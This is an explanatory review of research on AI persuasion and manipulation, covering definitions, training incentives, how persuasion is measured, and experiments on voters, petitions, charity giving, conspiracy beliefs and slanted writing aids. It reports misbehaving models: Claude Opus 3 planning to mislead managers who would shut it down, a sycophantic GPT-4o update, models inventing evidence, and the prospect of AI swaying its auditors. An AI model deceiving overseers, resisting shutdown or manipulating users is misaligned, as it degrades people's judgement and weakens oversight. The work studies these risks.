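# Using AI to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour: how it works and when it becomes severe

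## What counts as manipulation by AI, and what is meant by "mind control"?

AI manipulates people when it influences them by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, usually without their noticing. The systems involved are mostly chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast quantities of it. People now ask these chatbots about money, illness, politics and their marriages, and the answers can change what they think and do. Much of that influence is welcome. Concerns range from sales pitches that look like neutral advice to "mind control", the popular name for AI that could make almost anyone believe or do almost anything.

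AI researchers took the term "manipulation" from philosophy, where its definition was still disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It says researchers disagree about how to distinguish this from legitimate influence.

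### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Influence is the broadest of the terms. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) defined it as a system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Influence through communication is persuasion, and whether it is acceptable depends on how it works on the person. In an invented example, a woman needs £5,000 for a car and asks her bank's assistant whether to borrow it from the bank. The bank charges 2% a month over three years, or about £196 a month and £7,060 in all. A credit union charges half that rate and would cost her about £1,080 less, but takes two weeks to pay out.

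In rational persuasion, the assistant sets out both offers, points out that she cannot get to work next week without a car, and recommends the bank. She can check the figures, ask a friend, and reject the argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes this as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The advice is not manipulative merely because the bank profits if she agrees.

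Now suppose the assistant has a record of earlier chats in which she mentioned a warning from her employer. Its replies keep returning to that warning, give the price only as £45 a week, and ask how she would explain another absence. Every statement is true, but the conversation is still manipulation because it works by keeping her frightened and away from the comparison that would help her. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use in judging) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar line between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and influence that escapes scrutiny, often by hiding the influencer's aim.

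If the assistant tells her that no other lender would accept her, that is deception, which means deliberately creating a false belief, even if she reasons faultlessly from it. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. So do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, who point out that true statements can also mislead. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real recent crashes.

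Coercion does not require a trick. The assistant tells the borrower that the bank will cancel her overdraft tomorrow unless she signs today. She understands the situation, and signing is the sensible thing to do because the bank has removed every other option she could accept. Carroll and colleagues distinguish coercion from manipulation on the grounds that coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact and relies on it. They also raise the awkward case of a search engine or recommender that decides which options its users see, and allow that this could amount to coercive power. An assistant that left the credit union off its list would fit their description, although manipulation seems the better word, since the borrower never learns that anything is missing.

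Real conversations mix these. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. Emotion is not a reliable marker of manipulation either. Graphic smoking warnings frighten people without telling them anything new, but it is far from clear that they are manipulative. In the loan case, the danger of losing the job is both frightening and relevant.

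Results are hard to use when the definition behind them doesn't separate manipulation from persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, counts any significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. It reports success rates of 82.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 98.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this measure, an assistant that persuaded the woman to choose the credit union using only arithmetic would score as highly as one that scared her into choosing the bank.

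### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

Whether an assistant has anything to gain from frightening a borrower depends on its training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, mostly text. Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including sales letters and propaganda. Everything after that is post-training. Developers first give the model good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the company updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The reward is a score that may reflect whether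 an answer was correct, whether it was safe, or whether users liked it. Collecting human ratings is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, whether it does so for good reasons or bad ones.

### Four aspects of manipulation by a machine

Carroll and colleagues concentrated on manipulation that no designer had asked for, and described it along four lines: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

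An incentive exists, in their sense, when influencing a person would raise the system's reward in training. In their causal diagram, a system has an incentive to change a person's state of mind if a path runs from its action, through that state of mind, to its reward. Suppose the bank rewards its assistant for signed loans. The path then runs from the reply to the borrower's fear, the signature and finally the reward. There would be no such path if the bank rewarded only the accuracy of the quoted figures and checked them against its own records. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, since training may be too short or the system too weak to find that behaviour. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative text from its pre-training data. Incentives also depend on the time horizon, because a recommender cannot addict anyone with a single suggestion, but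 one that optimises over many steps has the opportunity to.

Intent is the hardest of the four to establish. Carroll and colleagues include it because it separates a system that manipulates by accident, for example while trying random replies in training, from one that does so reliably to achieve a goal. They attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They stress that this does not imply the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible.

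The definition is hard to apply to a language model. One proposed test of intent asks whether an action was at least as good as any alternative according to the system's own model of the world and its own goals, but nobody can simply look these up in a language model. Its internal categories may also differ from human ones, so a plan to influence somebody might not be recognisable as one inside the model. A behavioural test avoids the problem by changing the situation so that a tactic stops working, then checking whether the system moves to another tactic with the same effect. If the employer's warning stopped producing signatures and the assistant turned to flattery, it would be fair to say the assistant was acting with intent.

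Some AI systems now write out their reasoning before answering, which gives some evidence of whether they planned to mislead. Such evidence was scarce in 2023. In one test that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces, researchers told Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its managers would shut it down and replace it. The model's written reasoning ended in a choice to be vague and redirect the managers' attention, which looks very much like a plan to mislead. But the written reasoning is also a product of training, and it may not record everything that shaped the reply.

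Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But philosophers have found counterexamples. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists emotional blackmail as a manipulative tactic, even though the manipulator makes it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship. So covertness seems to be a strong sign of manipulation but not a strict requirement. It is also hard to measure, because people asked whether a system influenced them may be mistaken, or may say yes to be agreeable.

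Of the four aspects, harm is harder to define than it seems. On one account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, but nobody can observe the life she would have had, and people often change their minds without being manipulated. Influence can also have good results. Making organ donation the default exploits inertia to raise registrations, and many people would call that increase a benefit. Some researchers have therefore proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders maths exercises to improve learning would then be manipulative by design. Later work has used only some of the four aspects. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how chatbots manipulate over several turns, bases its definition on that of Carroll and colleagues. It keeps the covertness and the goal but does not require a harmful result.

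### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the way the influence works. Manipulation damages a person's control over her own decisions, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still end badly, as when someone follows good advice about a child's diet without knowing of an allergy, or when the woman takes the bank's loan for good reasons and then loses her job. The frightened borrower may by luck end up with the loan that suited her best, but the assistant has still interfered with her judgement.

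They recommend addressing the manipulative process before its outcomes, because outcomes vary too much from person to person. For example, advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. They also expect that manipulative processes tend to cause bad outcomes, so addressing the process would reduce those too.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction between process harm and outcome harm to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They measured process harm by counting the replies that contained cues such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They measured outcome harm by the change in what participants believed and did. In their finance task, which resembles the loan case, participants divided a hypothetical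 $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a model covertly instructed to favour one of them, and then divided the money again. A control group instead read cards that also favoured one fund.

In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had told it to use them, and 8.8% did when they had given it only the covert goal. Both versions changed people's minds more than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. This casts doubt on the hope that reducing manipulative phrasing will reduce the effect. It does not show that the version with fewer cues manipulated people by subtler means, because the outcome measure counts every change of mind, including any that honest argument produced.

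### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments use the same design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to a persuader or to a chat about a neutral topic, then asked for the rating again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference. The comparison group is needed because answers drift between ratings anyway. If average agreement ends at 62 among people who met the persuader and at 50 among the others, the effect is 12 percentage points. That does not mean that 12 people in 100 changed sides; most may have moved a little, or a few a long way. Some researchers report standard deviations instead, dividing the difference by the typical spread of the answers.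 With a spread of 30 points, a shift of 12 is 0.4 standard deviations. This helps in comparing studies that use different scales, but the same shift looks larger when opinions were closer together to begin with.

The measured effect depends as much on the comparison and the timing as on the unit. Comparing an AI with a neutral chat measures its whole effect, while comparing it with the slanted cards used by Akbulut and colleagues measures only what it adds to one-sided reading. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

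Some tests save money by having a program play the user instead of recruiting people. Gausen objects that these tests show only whether the AI's replies contain persuasive arguments. The effect of those arguments depends on who reads them, for how long and in what setting, and she regards randomised trials with people as the gold standard for measuring it.

### "Mind control" as the end of a scale

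The fear of mind control is older than AI. The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950, when the American journalist Edward Hunter used it to explain why prisoners in China and Korea cooperated with their captors. A 1956 US Army report found no conclusively documented case of it among American prisoners of the Korean War. With AI, "mind control" makes most sense as the extreme end of a scale of manipulation, where a system can reliably make most people adopt a target belief or behaviour, whatever their reasons against it.

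A system that is less persuasive than a friend is near the bottom of the scale of persuasive ability. A good car salesman ranks higher, though he does best with customers who already want a car. The most magnetic leaders in history rank well above him because they persuaded people to give up their old lives for a cause, although circumstances helped them a great deal. Superpersuasion is ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders. A superpersuasive system might be as compelling as one of those leaders to millions of people at once, with a different appeal for each, or it might get individuals to act out of character by methods they cannot understand. At the top of the scale, the right words or sounds would make a person do anything their body is capable of.

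Systems higher on this scale rank higher against human persuaders and have more power over the listener, but a system can rank high without having much power. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues out-persuaded champion debaters in typed conversation, but their average effect was about 14 points out of 100, on statements about British policy, among people who had agreed to take part. Even a system that out-persuades every human has limited power if persuasion can only change people's views a little. Nobody has demonstrated mind control in the sense defined here, with AI or by any other means, and whether anyone could is disputed.

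### Where the danger comes from

Serious harm does not require the end of the scale. It does require that something steers the influence, and the literature describes three possibilities.

A person or a state may direct the system. Criminals use AI to trick people into handing over money or passwords, and political actors use it to spread their views. In these cases the AI is a tool, and the intent clearly belongs to the human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents such cases but finds little systematic evidence that this kind of manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than what people write themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which the firms that build the models do the directing. By deciding which positions their systems will argue for, these firms could give one side of a public contest an advantage even if both sides had equal access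 to the systems.

A company may set targets that reward influence even if nobody there wants to manipulate anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its trial with a small number of users had not raised concerns because those users liked the model. A bank that scored its AI assistant on signed loans would be in the same position. Many researchers think the harm is gravest in cases like this, where rewards let a system discover for itself what influences people.

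A system may also pursue aims that it acquired in training and that nobody chose. Its most important targets would then be the people who supervise it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that such a system would sway the judgement of the people who audit it. In the loan case, the assistant would be persuading the bank's reviewers that the customers' complaints were unfounded. The evidence is weakest for this kind of manipulation. In the Claude Opus 3 test, the model did plan to mislead its managers, but the researchers had instructed it to defend its goal at all costs.

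## How well do AI systems persuade people in open conversation?

How much someone could gain by using a chatbot to manipulate people depends on how persuasive chatbots are. This is simplest to measure in open conversation, where the chatbot argues for a position and the person can question it, disagree or leave. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Newer models have since become more persuasive than humans.

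### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, AI models and human persuaders argued for the same ten statements about British policy. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed all of them to persuade by providing information.

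The researchers recruited four groups of human opponents. The first was random crowd workers, who served as a baseline. The second was 87 of the best performers from a four-round tournament among 1,154 people. The third was 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of them had been world champions. The debaters voted on which statements they wanted to argue and were paid to research them. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The effects below are relative to a neutral chat.

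| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, the same prizes, a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research, the same prizes and bonuses | 8.3 |
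| 43 of those debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

To check whether any individual was more persuasive than the AI, the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average, and the highest was 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

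To help the debaters catch up, the coaching had them practise against the AI that had beaten them, showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and let them look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only a point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

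These were typed conversations between strangers. Salespeople, politicians or someone the participant already knew and trusted might have done better than debaters. The platform also blocked pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept out AI-written text, but it also ruled out the prepared answers a canvasser might use elsewhere.

### Voters and campaign adverts

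People's opinions of the candidates in a national election should be firmer than their views on a policy statement, which many may hold only loosely. David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change these opinions before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the model had instructions to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge their views.

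Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University account of the research, reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The conversations changed opponents' views more than they strengthened supporters' views. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the conversations were more persuasive when they dealt with policies rather than the candidate's personality.

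Feeling a few points warmer towards a candidate rarely changes a person's vote. The social scientist Lisa Argyle observes in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbot changes how people feel about the opposing candidate but not about their own. Rand told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, as did one in 25 in the United States, but added that intentions are not the same as votes.

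Those experiments compared chatbots with adverts only indirectly, because the adverts came from earlier research with different people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two directly. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people, tested seven models on two American issues, a higher minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured average agreement. On tuition fees, a conversation raised that share by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a conversation raised it by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure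 from an earlier experiment.

The comparison favours the chatbots because they had more time to persuade people. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The advert may have been as persuasive per minute, or more so. Still, Chen and colleagues show that a conversation that holds someone's attention persuades them more than a standard advert they watch to the end.

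Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok the least. In the second, held in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all four changed people's views. All four also moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so this difference could reflect the models, the people they were talking to or the choice of issues.

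### The quantity and speed of information

In the expert comparison, AI replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. The debaters, who were among the best in the world, averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI limited to human speed and length to their second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. Without these limits, the AI had led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the limited version was only as persuasive as they were.

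The longer replies contained more apparent facts. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the pattern also held across just the human groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could detect no difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI. Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7.

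The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. This makes it harder to call the result rational persuasion. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them while also reading and typing.

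It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If people do use that last mental shortcut, a system that padded its case to exploit it would come close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. The results from the slowed AI don't show which explanation is right, because its replies were not only less full of facts but also shorter and later.

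Waldron reports that when researchers in the election experiments stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. A related experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories gives that objection some support. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the version barred from using facts made 7 claims per conversation, compared with 26 for the ordinary version. It also wrote a third fewer words, and its instructions ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations, so the test removed more than facts.

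Instructing chatbots to use more facts has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues told half of their chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to persuade with information, the instruction that had worked best in an earlier British study of nearly 77,000 people. Averaged across models, the information instruction made no difference. Effects were slightly larger with it for Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the first experiment. Shifts were no larger in conversations with more sources and numbers. They were larger when the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, but a chatbot may be more likely to do this with someone who is already being persuaded.

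A possible explanation is that recent models supply plenty of facts without being asked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the persuasion prompt and some of the issues from the British study, and counted about 2 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the original. If that is typical, telling a model to be informative makes less difference than it once did. There is still good evidence that the amount of information drives changes of opinion, but it comes mainly from comparing persuaders who say a lot with persuaders who say little.

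### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters most when it leads someone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get people in Britain to sign real petitions on causes such as voting reform, pig welfare and facial recognition. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so these conversations were less open than those in the election experiments.

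The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. In the first experiment, people who talked about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who talked about a neutral subject. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. Participants also gave more of their bonus money to the organisation and were less likely to redirect a donation to another charity.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. All of them raised signatures, and the gap between the best and worst was fairly small. One stirred empathy and outrage, and another had the person work out when and how they would act. A third described them as someone who lives by their values. A fourth led them from shared values through small commitments to a pledge, and a fifth asked them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. Two relied on information, one about the issue and the other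 about what a single person's action achieves. The eighth let the model combine the others as it saw fit, and it raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. Information about the issue raised them the least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions.

The researchers found no sign that AIs that changed people's opinions more also produced more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across the eight strategies. A strong link is unlikely, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed with so few points to compare, particularly as the strategies differed so little in how many signatures they produced. How much people said they had learned predicted how far their opinions moved, but not whether they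 signed.

Part of the explanation is that opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. The conversation gave those supporters an opportunity to sign and encouraged them to do so. An AI can therefore change what people do politically without changing what they believe, and opinion surveys would miss this influence.

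In the fourth expert experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave more on average. These larger donations accounted for most of its advantage over the canvassers.

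People can easily part with a pound that researchers have just given them. Neither this experiment nor the petitions show that a chatbot could persuade someone to give up their savings or change their vote.

### Arguing for things that are false

A system that persuades by the volume of its claims might be just as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to take part knowing that some of what they read might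 be inaccurate. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove its safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on average, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against the theory, 16% of whom moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against.

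Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so the figures are changes in belief from before to after it, with no control group for comparison. The researchers relied on earlier work in which people who chatted with an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

In the second experiment the researchers used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It argued for the conspiracies almost every time and raised participants' belief in them by 11.9 points. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model agreed and made up evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% confident.

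Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second AI that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. The participant who had reached 99% fell to 10%. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it also ended below its starting level. This is an encouraging sign that such beliefs don't take firm hold. Outside the experiment, however, nobody has the transcript or knows who needs correcting, and the correction may come weeks later or not at all.

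In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the instructions. They withdrew the model's permission to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Belief in the conspiracies rose by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while the AI that argued against them stayed about as effective. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the checkable claims made in support of a conspiracy. Belief rose less partly because the model did not really argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

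When the model did argue for the conspiracy after being instructed to be accurate, its effect was about two-thirds as large as before. It used mostly true statements, but left out context or placed facts side by side so that they suggested something false. Carroll and colleagues' example of the friend who talks about real plane crashes works the same way. Checking claims one at a time would not catch this. Someone who wants to mislead people could also leave out the instruction to be accurate, so as a safeguard it would have to come from the developer.

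The fourth experiment shows that a developer can build a model that mostly argues against conspiracy theories even when told to promote them. Each participant talked to one of four leading models, which were again allowed to invent evidence but kept their companies' safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracies by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy instead and lowered belief by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. Costello and colleagues did not find out which part of GPT-5.2's training made it behave differently.

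In that experiment, participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a conspiracy, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for the conspiracy, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be chance, and did not rise with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs picked up from a chatbot may spread more slowly than true ones, though a belief that people keep to themselves can still affect what they do.

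### How long the effects last, and on whom

Most of the persuasive effect disappears within months. Five to ten months after the expert comparison, the AI's effect was down to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Costello and colleagues measured belief only on the day of the experiment.

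These results all come from one or a few conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk to an AI many times. Even a short-lived effect can matter if it occurs in the week before a vote or just before someone signs a contract.

Participants were mostly paid volunteers from online survey platforms, so they had agreed to talk and were paid to stay. Those in the conspiracy experiments were also older than one might expect, averaging 59 in the first two. People who would never sign up may respond differently, though in the expert comparison the AI's lead held across nearly all the age groups, political leanings and other categories examined. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, and that frequent users of AI were harder to move. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

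These studies paid participants for their attention, which is the hardest condition to reproduce elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches tends to matter more than how persuasive it is, and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign's chatbot. General-purpose assistants reach people more easily, because hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with them every week, sometimes about politics.

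## Can an AI change people's views without their noticing?

People who ask an assistant to summarise a strike, finish a sentence or recommend a novel do not expect an argument, so they have little reason to look for one in the reply. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of early research, points out that people persuaded by an open argument know how and why they changed their minds, and can stand by the result. Victims of manipulation may not notice that their views have changed, and if they do, they cannot explain why.

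Covert influence works in short experiments, sometimes strikingly well. In an eight-week test published in November 2026, it hardly worked at all.

### Accurate answers with a slant

The choice of facts and wording can slant an accurate answer. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these choices in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using two episodes from American history: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 people stopped work, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

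The 1,912 participants, recruited to resemble the American population, each read one account of both events. Some read Wikipedia, and others read a summary by GPT-4o, which had been told only to act as a historian and teacher. The rest read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had pushed towards a liberal or conservative framing by giving the model political opinions from survey data. All the summaries kept to the facts. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

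Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47. Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summary averaged 3.57, compared with 3.67 for the liberal version and 3.36 for the conservative one. The ordinary summary moved opinion 0.1 points (0.14 standard deviations) further than Wikipedia did, although nobody had asked for a slant. GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing when it summarised a wide range of similar events. But Wikipedia's editors make choices of emphasis too, so the experiment doesn't show which source was closer to neutral.

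The liberal version affected readers of every political leaning, while the conservative version mainly affected conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have clashed with the model's own leaning.

The researchers report no measure of whether readers noticed the framing. Probably few could have, since each person saw only one account of each event. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the research, the effects are modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The experiment could not test whether they compound because it had only one sitting.

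### Suggestions while a person writes

Email programs and word processors now suggest ways to finish a sentence, which the writer can accept, change or ignore. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

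Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues extended this to weightier topics in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, about as far as open conversations with an AI moved people in the expert comparison, though the topics and participants were different.

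The suggestions also influenced people more than similar material shown as static text, so exposure to the arguments cannot fully explain the effect. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest of the explanation in the writing process. They interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session while playing back a screen recording of it, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

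Without an assistant, a writer searches memory for something to say, puts it into words and then judges the result. With one, a suggestion often appeared before writers had finished thinking, and they turned to judging it, mostly by asking whether they agreed. If they did, they built on it, and the essay developed in the direction of the suggestion. The logs are consistent with this account, because people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to cover it in the finished essay, even after the researchers controlled for any suggested text they had accepted directly.

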